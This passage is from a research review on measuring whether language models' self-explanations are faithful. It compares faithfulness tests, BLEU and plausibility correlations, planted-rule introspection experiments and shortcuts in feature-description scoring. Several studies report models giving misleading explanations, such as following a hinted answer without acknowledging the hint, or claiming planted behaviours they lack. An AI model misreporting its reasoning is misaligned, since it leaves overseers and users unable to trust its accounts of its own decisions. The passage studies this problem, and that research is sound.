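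Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all of these tests, including their own, measure self-consistency and not faithfulness. A faithful explanation has to be consistent with the model's behaviour, but an unfaithful one can be consistent too, if the model produces its answers and explanations by separate processes that happen to agree. They conclude that only examining the model's inner workings could show whether an explanation is faithful, and perhaps even that could not, because nobody has said how much the two processes would have to share.

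This point is right about what passing a test can prove, but it matters less for catching failures. If the model that reacts to "nobody" writes explanation A and then answers "contradiction" for a silent stage, its explanation was misleading, regardless of its internal computation. Consistency over enough well-chosen inputs may also be most of what someone needs from faithfulness if they want to predict what the model will do next.

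### How far the tests agree

Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight existing tests and CC-SHAP on 11 models. Several of the tests apply to reasoning written before the answer. One suggests an answer in the question, and the model fails if it follows the suggestion without mentioning it. Another cuts the reasoning short, and the model passes if its answer changes, since that shows it needed the rest. A third rewords the reasoning, and the model passes if its answer stays the same. These are the shares of 100 e-SNLI examples that passed:

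| Test | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B (chat) | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words inserted | 65% | 60% | 58% |
| Answer suggested | 1% | 47% | 100% |
| Reasoning cut short | 53% | 32% | 0% |
| Reasoning reworded | 47% | 59% | 100% |

The models rank in opposite orders in the last two rows, so the differences in pass rates between tests are not harmless. The order reverses because GPT-2 hardly ever changes its answer, whatever happens to the reasoning, so it fails every test that requires a change and passes every test that forbids one. Only 37% of its answers were correct, where guessing would give 33%, so it may have had no meaningful reasons for an explanation to describe.

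Most of the tests also gave noticeably different results when Parcalabescu and Frank repeated them, because the models wrote different explanations each time. CC-SHAP was much more stable, but it takes about four minutes per example.

The tests give conflicting results on whether larger models explain themselves more faithfully. Flip rates rise steeply with size, and Siegel and colleagues got their best results on e-SNLI and ComVE from the largest Llama 2. Parcalabescu and Frank found no trend. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the normalised gain rose with size among the Qwen 3 models but showed no clear pattern among proprietary ones. In November 2026, Sun still described validating faithfulness tests as an open problem, because each test relies on different assumptions and the conclusions vary with the task and the model.

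### Models with known reasons

When the tests disagree, some of them must be wrong, but researchers can't tell which without models whose reasons they already know, like the two guitar models. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) creates such models by changing the information stored in a model. One version stores that Rihanna is a researcher, another that she is a lawyer. Both answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons, so an explanation that is faithful for one version is unfaithful for the other.

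They then gave each test a faithful and an unfaithful explanation of the same answer, and counted how often the faithful one scored higher. They call this share diagnosticity. A test with continuous scores that guessed at random would reach 0.50. These are the results for two of their four tasks, checking facts and answering questions that take several steps, with Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B:

| Test | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Several steps, Qwen | Several steps, Gemma |
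|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP (explanation after answer) | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning cut short | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Reasoning replaced with dots | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Mistakes added to reasoning | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Reasoning reworded | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Simulatability on the same input | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Words inserted | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

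No test was significantly better than chance for both models on all four tasks. Rewording the reasoning came closest, scoring above 0.50 in all eight cases, but significantly so in only five. Replacing the reasoning with dots worked very well for one model on facts but favoured the unfaithful explanation for the other.

The scores in the last two rows make the tests look worse than they are. These tests give only a few possible scores, and Zaman and Srivastava count a tie as a miss, so a pass-or-fail test decided by a coin flip for each explanation would get 0.25, not 0.50. The insertion test probably scored exactly zero because the researchers had written both explanations in advance, so neither could mention a random word inserted later. When Zaman and Srivastava switched the tests of reasoning from pass-or-fail to continuous scores, diagnosticity rose every time, in one case from 0.03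 to 0.75. This supports Siegel and colleagues' decision to use probabilities.

The study's own measure of faithfulness is also imperfect. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava changed a belief by stating the new fact in the prompt, and a model may not fully adopt it. They checked whether each model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one. It nearly always did on the fact-checking task, but less than half the time on a task about capital cities, so the edits may have caused the low scores there. The models were also small, although versions of Qwen with up to 72 billion parameters showed no consistent improvement.

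A researcher who found that BLEU correlates with one of these tests would therefore need to repeat the comparison with a test that works differently. Predicting answers to related inputs is a natural choice, but Zaman and Srivastava tested simulatability only on the original input, so their results don't show how well this version would identify the faithful explanation.

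## Are explanations that resemble human ones more faithful?

The most direct way to find out would be to score the same explanations with BLEU or CIDEr and with a faithfulness test, then correlate the scores. No published study appears to have done this. The closest work is a thesis that reports both kinds of score for the same systems, and a few studies that compare faithfulness with plausibility or human rationales.

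Researchers have assumed different answers to this question. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explainable models that combine text and images, lists BLEU, CIDEr and similar metrics as ways to evaluate faithfulness, on the grounds that self-explaining models learn from human explanations. *Faithful Attention Explainer* (2024) argues that these scores only measure the quality of the language. For explanations of image classifiers, it adds a separate check that finds the part of the picture that most influenced the classifier, such as a bird's wing, and looks for a mention of that part in the explanation. This check uses human references only to determine which phrases count as a mention.

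### An explainer that can only guess

Ambsdorf (2023), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, studied e-UG, the model with the highest human ratings in *e-ViL*. One network in e-UG answers the question, and a second network, GPT-2, writes the explanation using the first network's internal features and answer, along with the text of the question. Ambsdorf trained versions of e-UG that withheld some of these inputs from GPT-2.

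To measure faithfulness, Ambsdorf used the same idea as CC-SHAP, with a different way of calculating what each input word contributed. The table calls the result "similarity":

| What GPT-2 receives | e-SNLI-VE: BLEU-4 | CIDEr | Similarity | VQA-X: BLEU-4 | CIDEr | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features, answer, question | 9.3 | 84.2 | 0.52 | 20.9 | 66.7 | 0.64 |
| Features, answer | 9.7 | 83.1 | 0.57 | 20.1 | 62.5 | 0.55 |
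| Features, question | 9.7 | 84.1 | 0.59 | 22.6 | 73.1 | 0.48 |
| Features | 9.4 | 83.1 | 0.65 | 20.7 | 65.5 | 0.49 |
| Answer, question | 9.6 | 79.2 | 0.45 | 21.9 | 68.2 | 0.60 |
| Answer | 2.3 | 12.7 | | 17.2 | 53.1 | |

The most revealing result comes from the fifth version, which has no access to the picture or to the workings of the answering network, so its explanations can only be guesses about why that network chose its answer. Its BLEU-4 is still slightly higher than the full model's on both datasets. In one example, the picture shows someone riding a horse, and the hypothesis is that a person is at a diner ordering an omelette. The full model's explanation was that nobody can ride a horse and order an omelette at the same time. The fifth version's explanation was that a person can't be at a diner and at a restaurant at the same time.

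Even the last version, which receives only the answer, gets 82% of the full model's BLEU-4 on VQA-X. On e-SNLI-VE it gets a quarter, because that dataset has only three possible answers, which reveal little about the explanation.

Correlations calculated from the first five rows don't support the overlap metrics either. BLEU-4 correlates with similarity at −0.07 on e-SNLI-VE and −0.19 on VQA-X, and CIDEr correlates with it at 0.68 and −0.26. With five systems, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 to be significant, so none of these shows a relationship in either direction.

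The faithfulness measure is also questionable. Ambsdorf expected the fifth version to have the lowest similarity, and it did on e-SNLI-VE, but it came second on VQA-X. Two other measures tested whether the inputs that mattered for the explanation also mattered for the answer. Their correlations with similarity on single explanations were all below 0.2. The thesis therefore doesn't establish how BLEU relates to faithfulness, but it does show that cutting the explainer off from the answering network barely affects BLEU.

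*MaNtLE* (2023), which describes in words how a classifier decides, also reports BLEU alongside a measure of faithfulness. The measure applies the explanation to the inputs and counts how often the result matches the classifier's label. MaNtLE's explanations never put "not" before a label, and they were less faithful on tasks where the correct description needed it. Leaving out "not" can reverse the prediction but may lower the BLEU score only slightly, as the guitar example showed.

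### Plausible explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Only one of these studies compares human ratings of individual explanations with a test of their faithfulness. Chen and colleagues, who introduced simulation precision, collected four explanations for each input. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote one before answering and one after. In one task, the models answered questions that require several steps of reasoning, and in the other, they chose the better of two replies to a post. Annotators rated each explanation's plausibility, meaning whether it was factually correct and logically coherent.

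For each input, the researchers correlated plausibility with precision across the four explanations, then averaged the correlations over inputs. The Pearson correlation averaged 0.012 and the Spearman rank correlation averaged 0.021. Knowing which explanation people found most plausible therefore gave almost no information about which one best predicted the model's other answers.

Noise probably weakened the measured correlation of 0.021 between plausibility and precision a little, but it is unlikely to have hidden a strong relationship. The annotators' plausibility ratings correlated with each other at only about 0.38, and precision must be noisy too, since each explanation had only about five or six usable related inputs. If both measurements had a reliability of 0.38, noise would shrink any true correlation to 38% of its size, so the true value would be about 0.06.

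The choice of explanations matters more, because the comparison left out the low-precision explanations that Chen and colleagues had obtained for answers a model rejected. Those answers were wrong, so raters would probably have found the explanations implausible too, and including them would have raised the correlation. The near-zero result therefore applies only to ordinary explanations by two fairly capable models. Plausibility may still be informative when some of the explanations are nonsense.

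Also, the result is about individual explanations rather than models. GPT-4's explanations were more precise than GPT-3.5's, by 5.5 percentage points on one task and 6.5 on the other. If people also preferred GPT-4's explanations on average, ranking the two models by plausibility would give the correct order, even though plausibility is almost useless for choosing between single explanations.

These models are from 2023, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with newer ones. Limpijankit and colleagues measured precision for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached 0.93 on news summaries when it explained its approach first. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* covers 18 models released since. Neither study's main results include plausibility ratings.

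### Better models do better on both

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) found a positive relationship, but it compared whole models. It tested six versions of Google's Gemma 2, in three sizes, each with and without instruction tuning (the further training that turns a text predictor into a chat model).

Their faithfulness measure uses activation patching, which changes a model's internal state while it runs. They run the model on the original input and save its internal states. Then they replace a few words so that a different answer becomes correct, and run the model again. During this second run, they copy in the saved state for one word at one layer and record how much this restores the original output's likelihood. Repeating this for every word and layer gives one grid of numbers for the answer and another for the explanation. Causal faithfulness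 is the cosine similarity of the two grids.

To measure plausibility, Yeo and colleagues showed GPT-4o the question, the answer, the candidate explanation and some human reference explanations, and asked it to grade the candidate on six statements, so their plausibility score is a reference-based metric. One statement was that the explanation of how the model works is accurate, which GPT-4o had no way to check.

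The correlation between plausibility and causal faithfulness was positive on e-SNLI and stronger on ComVE, a test of common sense. Yeo and colleagues urge caution because the sample is only six models, so a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be significant.

Their results on ComVE suggest a simple reason for the relationship:

| Gemma 2 model | Correct answers | Causal faithfulness | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
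| 2B | 52% | −0.06 | 0.82 |
| 2B, tuned | 69% | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| 9B | 68% | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| 9B, tuned | 91% | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| 27B | 86% | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| 27B, tuned | 95% | 0.51 | 0.76 |

Across the six rows, causal faithfulness correlates with accuracy at about 0.85. Models that are better at the task probably also write better explanations, so a judge can agree with the faithfulness scores just by recognising good writing and sound arguments. CC-SHAP correlates at only 0.14 with accuracy and 0.24 with causal faithfulness, so a study that used it might not have found the same relationship with plausibility.

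*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* supports the idea that ability drives faithfulness scores. It used insertion tests on 75 models with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. All its faithfulness scores rose with task performance, and with size within each model family. If plausibility also rises with ability, plausibility and faithfulness scores will correlate in almost any collection of strong and weak models.

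Among the best models, extra ability may no longer make explanations more faithful, in which case it can't make plausibility and faithfulness rise together. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, 15.1% of explanations by the smallest Qwen 3 model were highly misleading, compared with 7.4% for the 32-billion-parameter version. But the rate was 8.4% for GPT-5 nano and 7.7% for the much stronger GPT-5.2, and it was lower for Gemini 3 Flash (5.8%) than for Gemini 3 Pro (7.8%).

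### Changing one without the other

When two things are correlated because they share a cause, changing one directly may not change the other. In a primary school, children with bigger feet read better because they are older, so bigger feet alone wouldn't improve a child's reading. Similarly, faithfulness and human-likeness may both rise with model size, but making a model's explanations more human-like won't necessarily make them more faithful.

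Kalyvas and colleagues provide data on both the correlation and the intervention. Their models wrote counterfactuals for film reviews and e-SNLI pairs. The researchers measured faithfulness by the flip rate, and human-likeness by how many of the edits fell on words that annotators had marked as evidence:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{edits inside the human rationale}}{\text{all edits}}$$

In the guitar case, suppose the annotator marked "plays" and "guitar" in the premise, and the model changes "plays guitar" to "sits quietly". Both edits fall on marked words, so the overlap is 1. But if the model's answer depends only on "nobody", the edits don't change it and the counterfactual fails. An explanation can therefore get the highest score for human-likeness even though it fails the faithfulness test.

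Both measures rose steeply with size. The rank correlation with model size was 0.87 for the flip rate and 0.78 for overlap. These are the results for the smallest and largest models in each family, averaged over three ways of prompting:

| Task and family | Flip rate, smallest → largest | Overlap, smallest → largest |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Llama 3 | 0.04 → 0.89 | 0.33 → 0.50 |
| Film reviews, Qwen 2.5 | 0.12 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.59 |
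| e-SNLI, Llama 3 | 0.20 → 0.89 | 0.26 → 0.51 |
| e-SNLI, Qwen 2.5 | 0.51 → 0.94 | 0.34 → 0.50 |

Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that faithful self-explanations also align more closely with human ones. Under their basic prompt, the flip rate and overlap correlate at about 0.79 across the 20 combinations of model and task. Someone who saw only these figures might use overlap as an easy substitute for a faithfulness test.

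Then they changed the prompt. In one variant, the model first listed the words that had caused its answer and then edited only those words. In another, it wrote the counterfactual in the same conversation in which it had given its answer. The averages come out as follows:

| Prompt | Flip rate, all 20 combinations | Overlap, all 20 | Flip rate, three largest Qwen models | Overlap, three largest Qwen models |
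|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Same conversation | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| List the words first | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.53 |

Listing the words first raised overlap in 18 of the 20 combinations. Kalyvas and colleagues write that it also lowered faithfulness, but their results are more mixed. Compared with the basic prompt, the flip rate rose in 11 combinations and fell in 9, and its average hardly changed. The flip rate fell on both tasks for each of the three largest Qwen models, but for the largest Llama model it rose on film reviews and stayed level on e-SNLI. Compared with the same-conversation prompt, the flip rate fell in 13 combinations.

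Even on this more cautious reading, the correlation didn't hold under the intervention. If being more human-like made explanations more faithful, the combinations where overlap rose most should also have gained most in flip rate. Across the 20 combinations, changes in overlap and flip rate correlated at only about 0.05. Some of these changes are small enough to be noise, which would weaken the correlation. But the three largest Qwen models' explanations clearly became more human-like while their flip rate fell, so a researcher choosing between prompts by overlap would have picked the one that gave the least faithful explanations for these models.

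Kalyvas and colleagues suggest that the instruction leads a model to favour words that look like evidence, whether or not those words led to its answer. Training may have a similar effect. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes convincing explanations partly to training on human preferences, which doesn't require the model to report how it reached an answer. Chen and colleagues likewise warn that training models to win people's approval may not make their explanations more precise.

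The Gemma 2 results are some evidence against that warning, because the tuned versions had higher causal faithfulness than the untuned ones at every size on ComVE. But tuning also raised accuracy by 9 to 23 percentage points, and only the untuned models received worked examples in their prompts. It is therefore hard to tell whether learning to please people contributed to the improvement.

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* tests the opposite intervention, in which small Llama models were trained further and rewarded for explanations that depended on the same input words as their answers. The explanations stayed near the top of the plausibility scale, so at least in this case, training for faithfulness didn't make them noticeably less convincing.

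### Why the correlations don't add up

It is tempting to argue in two steps: the metric agrees with human ratings, human ratings go with faithfulness, so the metric must go with faithfulness too. Correlations don't work this way unless they are very strong. If the metric correlates with plausibility at $r_{mp}$, and plausibility correlates with faithfulness at $r_{pf}$, then the metric's correlation with faithfulness can be anything in the range

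$$r_{mp}\,r_{pf} \;\pm\; \sqrt{(1-r_{mp}^2)(1-r_{pf}^2)}$$

The formula comes from partial correlation, which measures how two things are related once we remove whatever a third thing explains. The partial correlation between metric and faithfulness, with plausibility removed, is

$$\frac{r_{mf}-r_{mp}\,r_{pf}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{mp}^2)(1-r_{pf}^2)}}$$

where $r_{mf}$ is the correlation we want to know. Like any correlation, this has to lie between −1 and 1, and solving for $r_{mf}$ gives the range above.

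BERTScore had the highest correlation with human ratings across all of *e-ViL*, at 0.293. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.021 between plausibility and precision. Together, these figures allow a correlation between BERTScore and faithfulness of anything from −0.95 to 0.96. The two numbers come from different models, tasks and kinds of rating, so the range is only an illustration. It is so wide because a correlation of 0.293 leaves about 91% of the variance in BERTScore unexplained by plausibility, and that part could be related to faithfulness in almost any way.

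Stronger correlations narrow the range. The best rank correlation between GPT-3.5's ratings and those of trained students was 0.849. The table combines both figures with some invented values for the second step:

| Metric and plausibility | Plausibility and faithfulness | Possible range for metric and faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.293 | 0.021 | −0.95 to 0.96 |
| 0.293 | 0.5 | −0.68 to 0.97 |
| 0.849 | 0.021 | −0.51 to 0.55 |
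| 0.849 | 0.5 | −0.03 to 0.88 |
| 0.849 | 0.7 | 0.22 to 0.97 |

If a metric correlates positively with plausibility, and plausibility correlates positively with faithfulness, the metric is sure to correlate positively with faithfulness only if the squares of those two correlations add up to more than 1. For a metric that correlates with plausibility at 0.293, plausibility and faithfulness would have to correlate at more than 0.95, while for one at 0.849, more than 0.53 would be enough.

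A metric that agreed perfectly with the human ratings would have the same correlation with faithfulness as the ratings. For explanations like those GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote, that correlation would be about 0.02.

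## References taken from the model itself

A reference can also describe how a particular model works, like the ones the engineer wrote for the two guitar models. Suppose the engineer had written the shortcut model's reference as "the model reacts to the word nobody". Candidate B, "the hypothesis contains the word nobody", would match four of the reference's seven words, for a ROUGE-1 of 0.57. Candidate A would match only "the" and get 0.14, and C would get 0. This ranking is the reverse of the one under the human reference.

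Learning what the engineer knows is the hard part. To do so, researchers can train a rule into a model, write an artificial function whose behaviour they know, or run experiments on an existing model.

### Planted rules

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two condos. For each character the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options, such as ceiling height. The character picks the option with the higher total

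$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,x_i$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of attribute *i* and $x_i$ is the option's value for it, rescaled so that attributes are comparable. To take an invented case with two attributes, suppose Macbeth gives natural light a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −40. A condo with values of 0.9 and 0.5 gets 72 − 20 = 52, so he prefers it to one with values of 0.4 and 0.1, which gets 28.

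The training data contained 50 choices per character but not the weights. After training, each model made 50 new choices per character, and the researchers used these to estimate its weights. In separate sessions, they asked the model how heavily it weighed each attribute. The answers are numbers, so their correlation with the estimated weights is enough to score them.

The reported weights correlated with the weights in use at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not learned the characters' choices, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. This comparison makes the result convincing. A model can't guess random weights from common sense, because Macbeth is as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. In the earlier Bayes' rule calculation, *b* is therefore close to zero, so a match is strong evidence.

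Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on examples of accurate reports for half of the characters. For the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Reports also improved for new characters with no planted weights, where the models relied on their own assumptions about what someone would want. GPT-4o's correlation for these characters rose from 0.46 to 0.71. People asked about their own choices have reached at most about 0.80. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) calls Plunkett and colleagues' finding the most carefully controlled positive result in its field.

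Even a planted rule is an imperfect reference, because a model may not learn it exactly. In Plunkett and colleagues' study, the weights the model used correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 and 0.87. A model that reported its real weights perfectly would therefore score only 0.84 or 0.87 against the planted ones. The researchers avoided this problem by scoring reports against the weights they had estimated from the model's choices.

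Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models and found that a model can follow a rule before it can report the rule. Early in training, the weights the 32-billion-parameter model used correlated with the planted ones at 0.82, but its reports correlated with the weights it used at only 0.25. Later these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training data included no reports. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models learned to choose about equally well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with the weights they used.

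A model's report can be accurate without coming from the process it describes. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have taught the models to choose by certain weights and, as a side effect, to state those weights. To look for a common cause, Atkinson and colleagues measured how much each part of the trained add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting. The cosine similarity between the two patterns of contributions averaged 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 models with inaccurate ones. So the accurate reports probably draw on some of the same stored information as the choices, which comparing reports with known weights could not have established.

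### Functions with known behaviour

Researchers who write a function themselves know exactly what it does. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 2,000 functions written for this purpose. Some do arithmetic or rearrange the letters of a word. Others look up facts, such as a country's capital, but return "undefined" for countries in one part of the world. A language model chooses inputs to try and then describes the function. This tests how well a model can explain another system, not how well it can explain its own answers.

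Schwettmann and colleagues mostly avoided comparing texts. When the model described the function in code, they ran the code and compared its output with the function's. When it used ordinary language, another language model read the description and chose which of three input-output pairs fitted it. On the functions that change words, GPT-4's code succeeded in 23% of cases, but its descriptions scored 82% on the multiple-choice test, where guessing would give 33%. The researchers note that the multiple-choice test is more forgiving of vague or slightly wrong descriptions.

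Functions like the capitals one each had ten test questions, two of them about the region with the exception. A description that omits the exception can still get the other eight right and score at least 80%. This leniency matters because the models tended to describe a function's general behaviour correctly but miss these local exceptions.

*Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (2023) tests explanations on 54 artificial modules that respond to known phrases. It scores each explanation by its BERTScore against the right phrase and also checks for certain expected words. Researchers can also give a neural network a known mechanism. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes how they can do this by translating a small program directly into a model's weights, or by training a model in a way that forces it to compute its answers by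 a chosen method.

### Models that explain their own computations

When researchers haven't built or altered a model to provide a reference explanation, the reference has to come from experiments on the model. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the results of such experiments to train models to explain themselves and to score the explanations. They asked three kinds of question.

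One kind of explanation that Li and colleagues studied was a description of what a feature represents. A feature is a direction in the long vector of numbers that a model passes from layer to layer. If a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description would be "city names". The references came from Neuronpedia, a public database of features with descriptions that language models wrote based on texts where each feature is active. GPT-4.1-mini graded how similar a new description was to the reference, from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues also used a check that doesn't involve the reference. A "simulator" model uses the description to predict where in a text the feature will be active, and the score is the correlation between these predictions and where the feature is actually active.

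Other questions were about cause and effect inside the model. The researchers used activation patching, as Yeo and colleagues did, to copy part of the model's internal state from a run on "Rome is the capital of" into a run on "Paris is the capital of". The explanation had to state whether the output changed, and to what.

The remaining kind of question was about the input. The model answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, such as "The answer is B", and the explanation has to state what it would answer without the hint. For this question and the one about internal states, the researchers obtained the reference by making the change and running the model. The explanations follow a fixed template, so exact matching works without penalizing paraphrases. An explanation with "would change" gets no credit when the reference is "would remain unchanged".

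Li and colleagues trained one copy of a model to explain the unchanged original, and trained a different model to explain the same original. These are the scores out of 100:

| Question | Explained model | Copy of the same model | Different model | Same model, no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features (judge) | Llama 3.1 8B | 76 | 70 | 40 |
| Internal states (exact match) | Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 42 | 3 |
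| Internal states (exact match) | Qwen3 8B | 64 | 54 | 5 |
| Hints (exact match) | Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 57 | 8 |
| Hints (exact match) | Qwen3 8B | 83 | 58 | 9 |

(The different model is Qwen3 8B where Llama is being explained, and Llama where Qwen3 is.)

Without training, the models did very badly. Qwen3 predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although Li and colleagues had worded the hints so that about half of the answers would change. Chua and Evans found the same tendency not to acknowledge a hint's influence.

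In every row, the copy explained the original better than the different model did. Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings, meaning that they can use information about themselves better than other models can. The advantage seems to depend on the two models having similar internal states, but they don't have to be identical. Two close relatives of Llama 3.1 8B, an earlier version and a chat version, both scored 77 on its features. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 74 at best.

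Llama's score is also a useful baseline. Llama predicted how hints affect Qwen3 using only the questions and its training examples, and it was still right 58% of the time. Much of Qwen3's 83% accuracy could therefore come from learning which questions tend to make models follow a hint. The extra 25 points are better evidence that Qwen3 was using information about itself.

### Wrong and outdated references

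Li and colleagues examined 100 feature descriptions that the judge had scored 0. Only about 27% were clear mistakes by the explaining model. Another 43.5% scored 0 because the reference was poor, and 11% because the judge made a mistake. The other 18% described features that are active so rarely that there were too few examples to describe them well.

One feature is active on phrases like "rather than" and "not". The reference, taken from Neuronpedia, describes it as representing technical terms about computational processes. The trained model gave a much better description, phrases that express comparisons or contrasts, but scored 0 because this disagreed with the reference. On the simulator check, the trained models' descriptions did slightly better than the references they had learned from, with a correlation of 0.45 against 0.43.

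Rerunning the model with the hint removed gives a more dependable reference than a written description, but that reference applies only to the model as it was when rerun. Training a model to explain itself can change its behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 8B on references taken from its original version, then compared its explanations with both its original and its current behaviour for hints, judgments of people's conduct and refusals of requests.

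When the two kinds of behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation matched its current behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for judgments and 63% for refusals. An evaluator using the old references would have counted these correct explanations as errors.

This happened only when the training also penalised changes in behaviour. Without that penalty, the model's behaviour changed more, and its explanations matched the original model better than the current one. An outdated reference would then make the explanations look more faithful than they were. Because old references can be too lenient as well as too strict, researchers have to repeat the experiments on the model being scored.

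A reference can also be correct but incomplete. If the guitar model reacts to both "nobody" and "empty", an engineer who tested only "nobody" would reject a truthful explanation that mentions "empty".

### Paraphrases, reversals and generic descriptions

Word overlap is no better at comparing meanings when the reference describes the model. Here are candidate B and two new explanations from the model that reacts to "nobody", scored against "the model reacts to the word nobody":

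| Explanation | True of the model? | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B:** "the hypothesis contains the word nobody" | Yes | 0 | 0.57 |
| "the model never reacts to the word nobody" | No | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| "the model reacts to the wording of the hypothesis" | Yes, but vague | 0.45 | 0.71 |

B gives the right reason, but its BLEU-4 is zero because it shares no run of four words with the reference. The second sentence reverses the reference's meaning and gets the highest scores.

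The third sentence is a problem even for a language-model judge, because it is true. It is equally true of the model that compares the two sentences, since that model also uses the hypothesis, so it doesn't help anyone tell the two models apart. A judge may still give it some credit. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) examines models with planted rules, such as answering in French whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. One of its grading scales runs from 1 to 5 and gives a 2 for a vague remark about being multilingual, which many language models could truthfully make. (The main results come from a different judge.)

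Vague self-descriptions seem to be common. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) concludes that asking a model how it would act gives evidence about AI assistants in general, not about that model. If most assistants behave alike, a description of the typical assistant will match most references. Planting random weights solves this problem because no general description can match them.

A model can also learn what kinds of rules researchers tend to plant. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains an add-on that gets models to report behaviours planted in them. The add-on also works on models unlike those used in its training, but it often makes a model with none of the planted behaviours claim to have one. If a test includes only models with planted behaviours from a short list, some of these guesses will be correct and will look like self-knowledge. The test therefore also needs to include models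 with nothing planted in them.

### Good scores without the explanation

In some tests, a scorer can do well without using the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found this in data used to score descriptions of features. In a test called fuzzing, a language model gets a description and a snippet of text with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. The feature's real activity determines the right answer.

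For one set of GPT-2 features, most of the snippets Neuronpedia stores with the feature active are 17 tokens long and have the feature's strongest activity on the ninth token. The marks almost always include the ninth token in these snippets, but almost never in snippets where the feature is inactive. One could therefore ignore the description and answer "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked.

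Chen compared this rule with the stored answers of language models on 500 features. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on active and on inactive snippets:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(P(\text{yes}\mid\text{active}) + P(\text{no}\mid\text{inactive})\big)$$

The rule reached an accuracy of 0.979, and the language models, which had the descriptions, reached 0.838. Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program that placed them. If the reconstructed positions on the inactive snippets are wrong, the rule's accuracy could be closer to 0.88. A rule that only counts the marks, and so doesn't depend on those positions, reached 0.969.

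The language models themselves showed little sign of using the ninth-token shortcut. They rarely followed it when it pointed to the wrong answer, though there were only 16 such cases per model. Chen also had a commercial model called Jev predict the activity of 49 features, on the stored snippets and on longer ones cut at random positions. Jev scored higher on the stored snippets for 44 of the features, but the two sets of scores ranked the features similarly (rank correlation 0.73). So a high score on the stored snippets is weak evidence that a description is good, but Chen did not show that the rankings are wrong.

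An obvious way to check whether a score depends on the explanation is to leave the explanation blank. Chen trained a small network to predict, from a description and a stored snippet, which tokens activate the feature. On new features, its predictions correlated with the real activity at 0.526. The table gives the share of this score that remained under different conditions:

| Training | Test | Share of the score |
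|---|---|---|
| With descriptions | Right description | 100% |
| With descriptions | Another feature's description | 31% |
| With descriptions | Blank | 12% |
| Without descriptions | Blank | 83% |

Chen decided before the experiment that if the network kept at least half of its score with a blank description, he would conclude that it used a shortcut. It kept only 12%, so it passed this test. But the last row shows that a network can get 83% of the score without ever having a description. The first network was not trained on blank descriptions, so it probably did badly on them because they were unfamiliar, not because the missing information was essential. Training a second network without descriptions is a fairer test. Gururangan and colleagues did much the same when they trained a classifier on SNLI hypotheses without the premises.

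Cutting the snippets at random positions removes the position shortcut. On these snippets, predictions based on the best fixed position for all features had a correlation of only 0.015 with the real activity. Jev scored 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with descriptions of other features, so it was clearly using the descriptions on these snippets. Chen recommends always reporting the model's score with the explanation alongside the best score a rule can get without it.

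Researchers can apply similar controls to self-explanations by scoring generic sentences and other models' explanations against the same references. In Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, the original models' reports were the controls. In the guitar case, the generic control could be "the model reacts to the wording of the hypothesis". It has a BLEU-4 of 0.45 and candidate B has 0, so BLEU-4 ranks B below the generic sentence even though B is the better explanation and the reference is correct.
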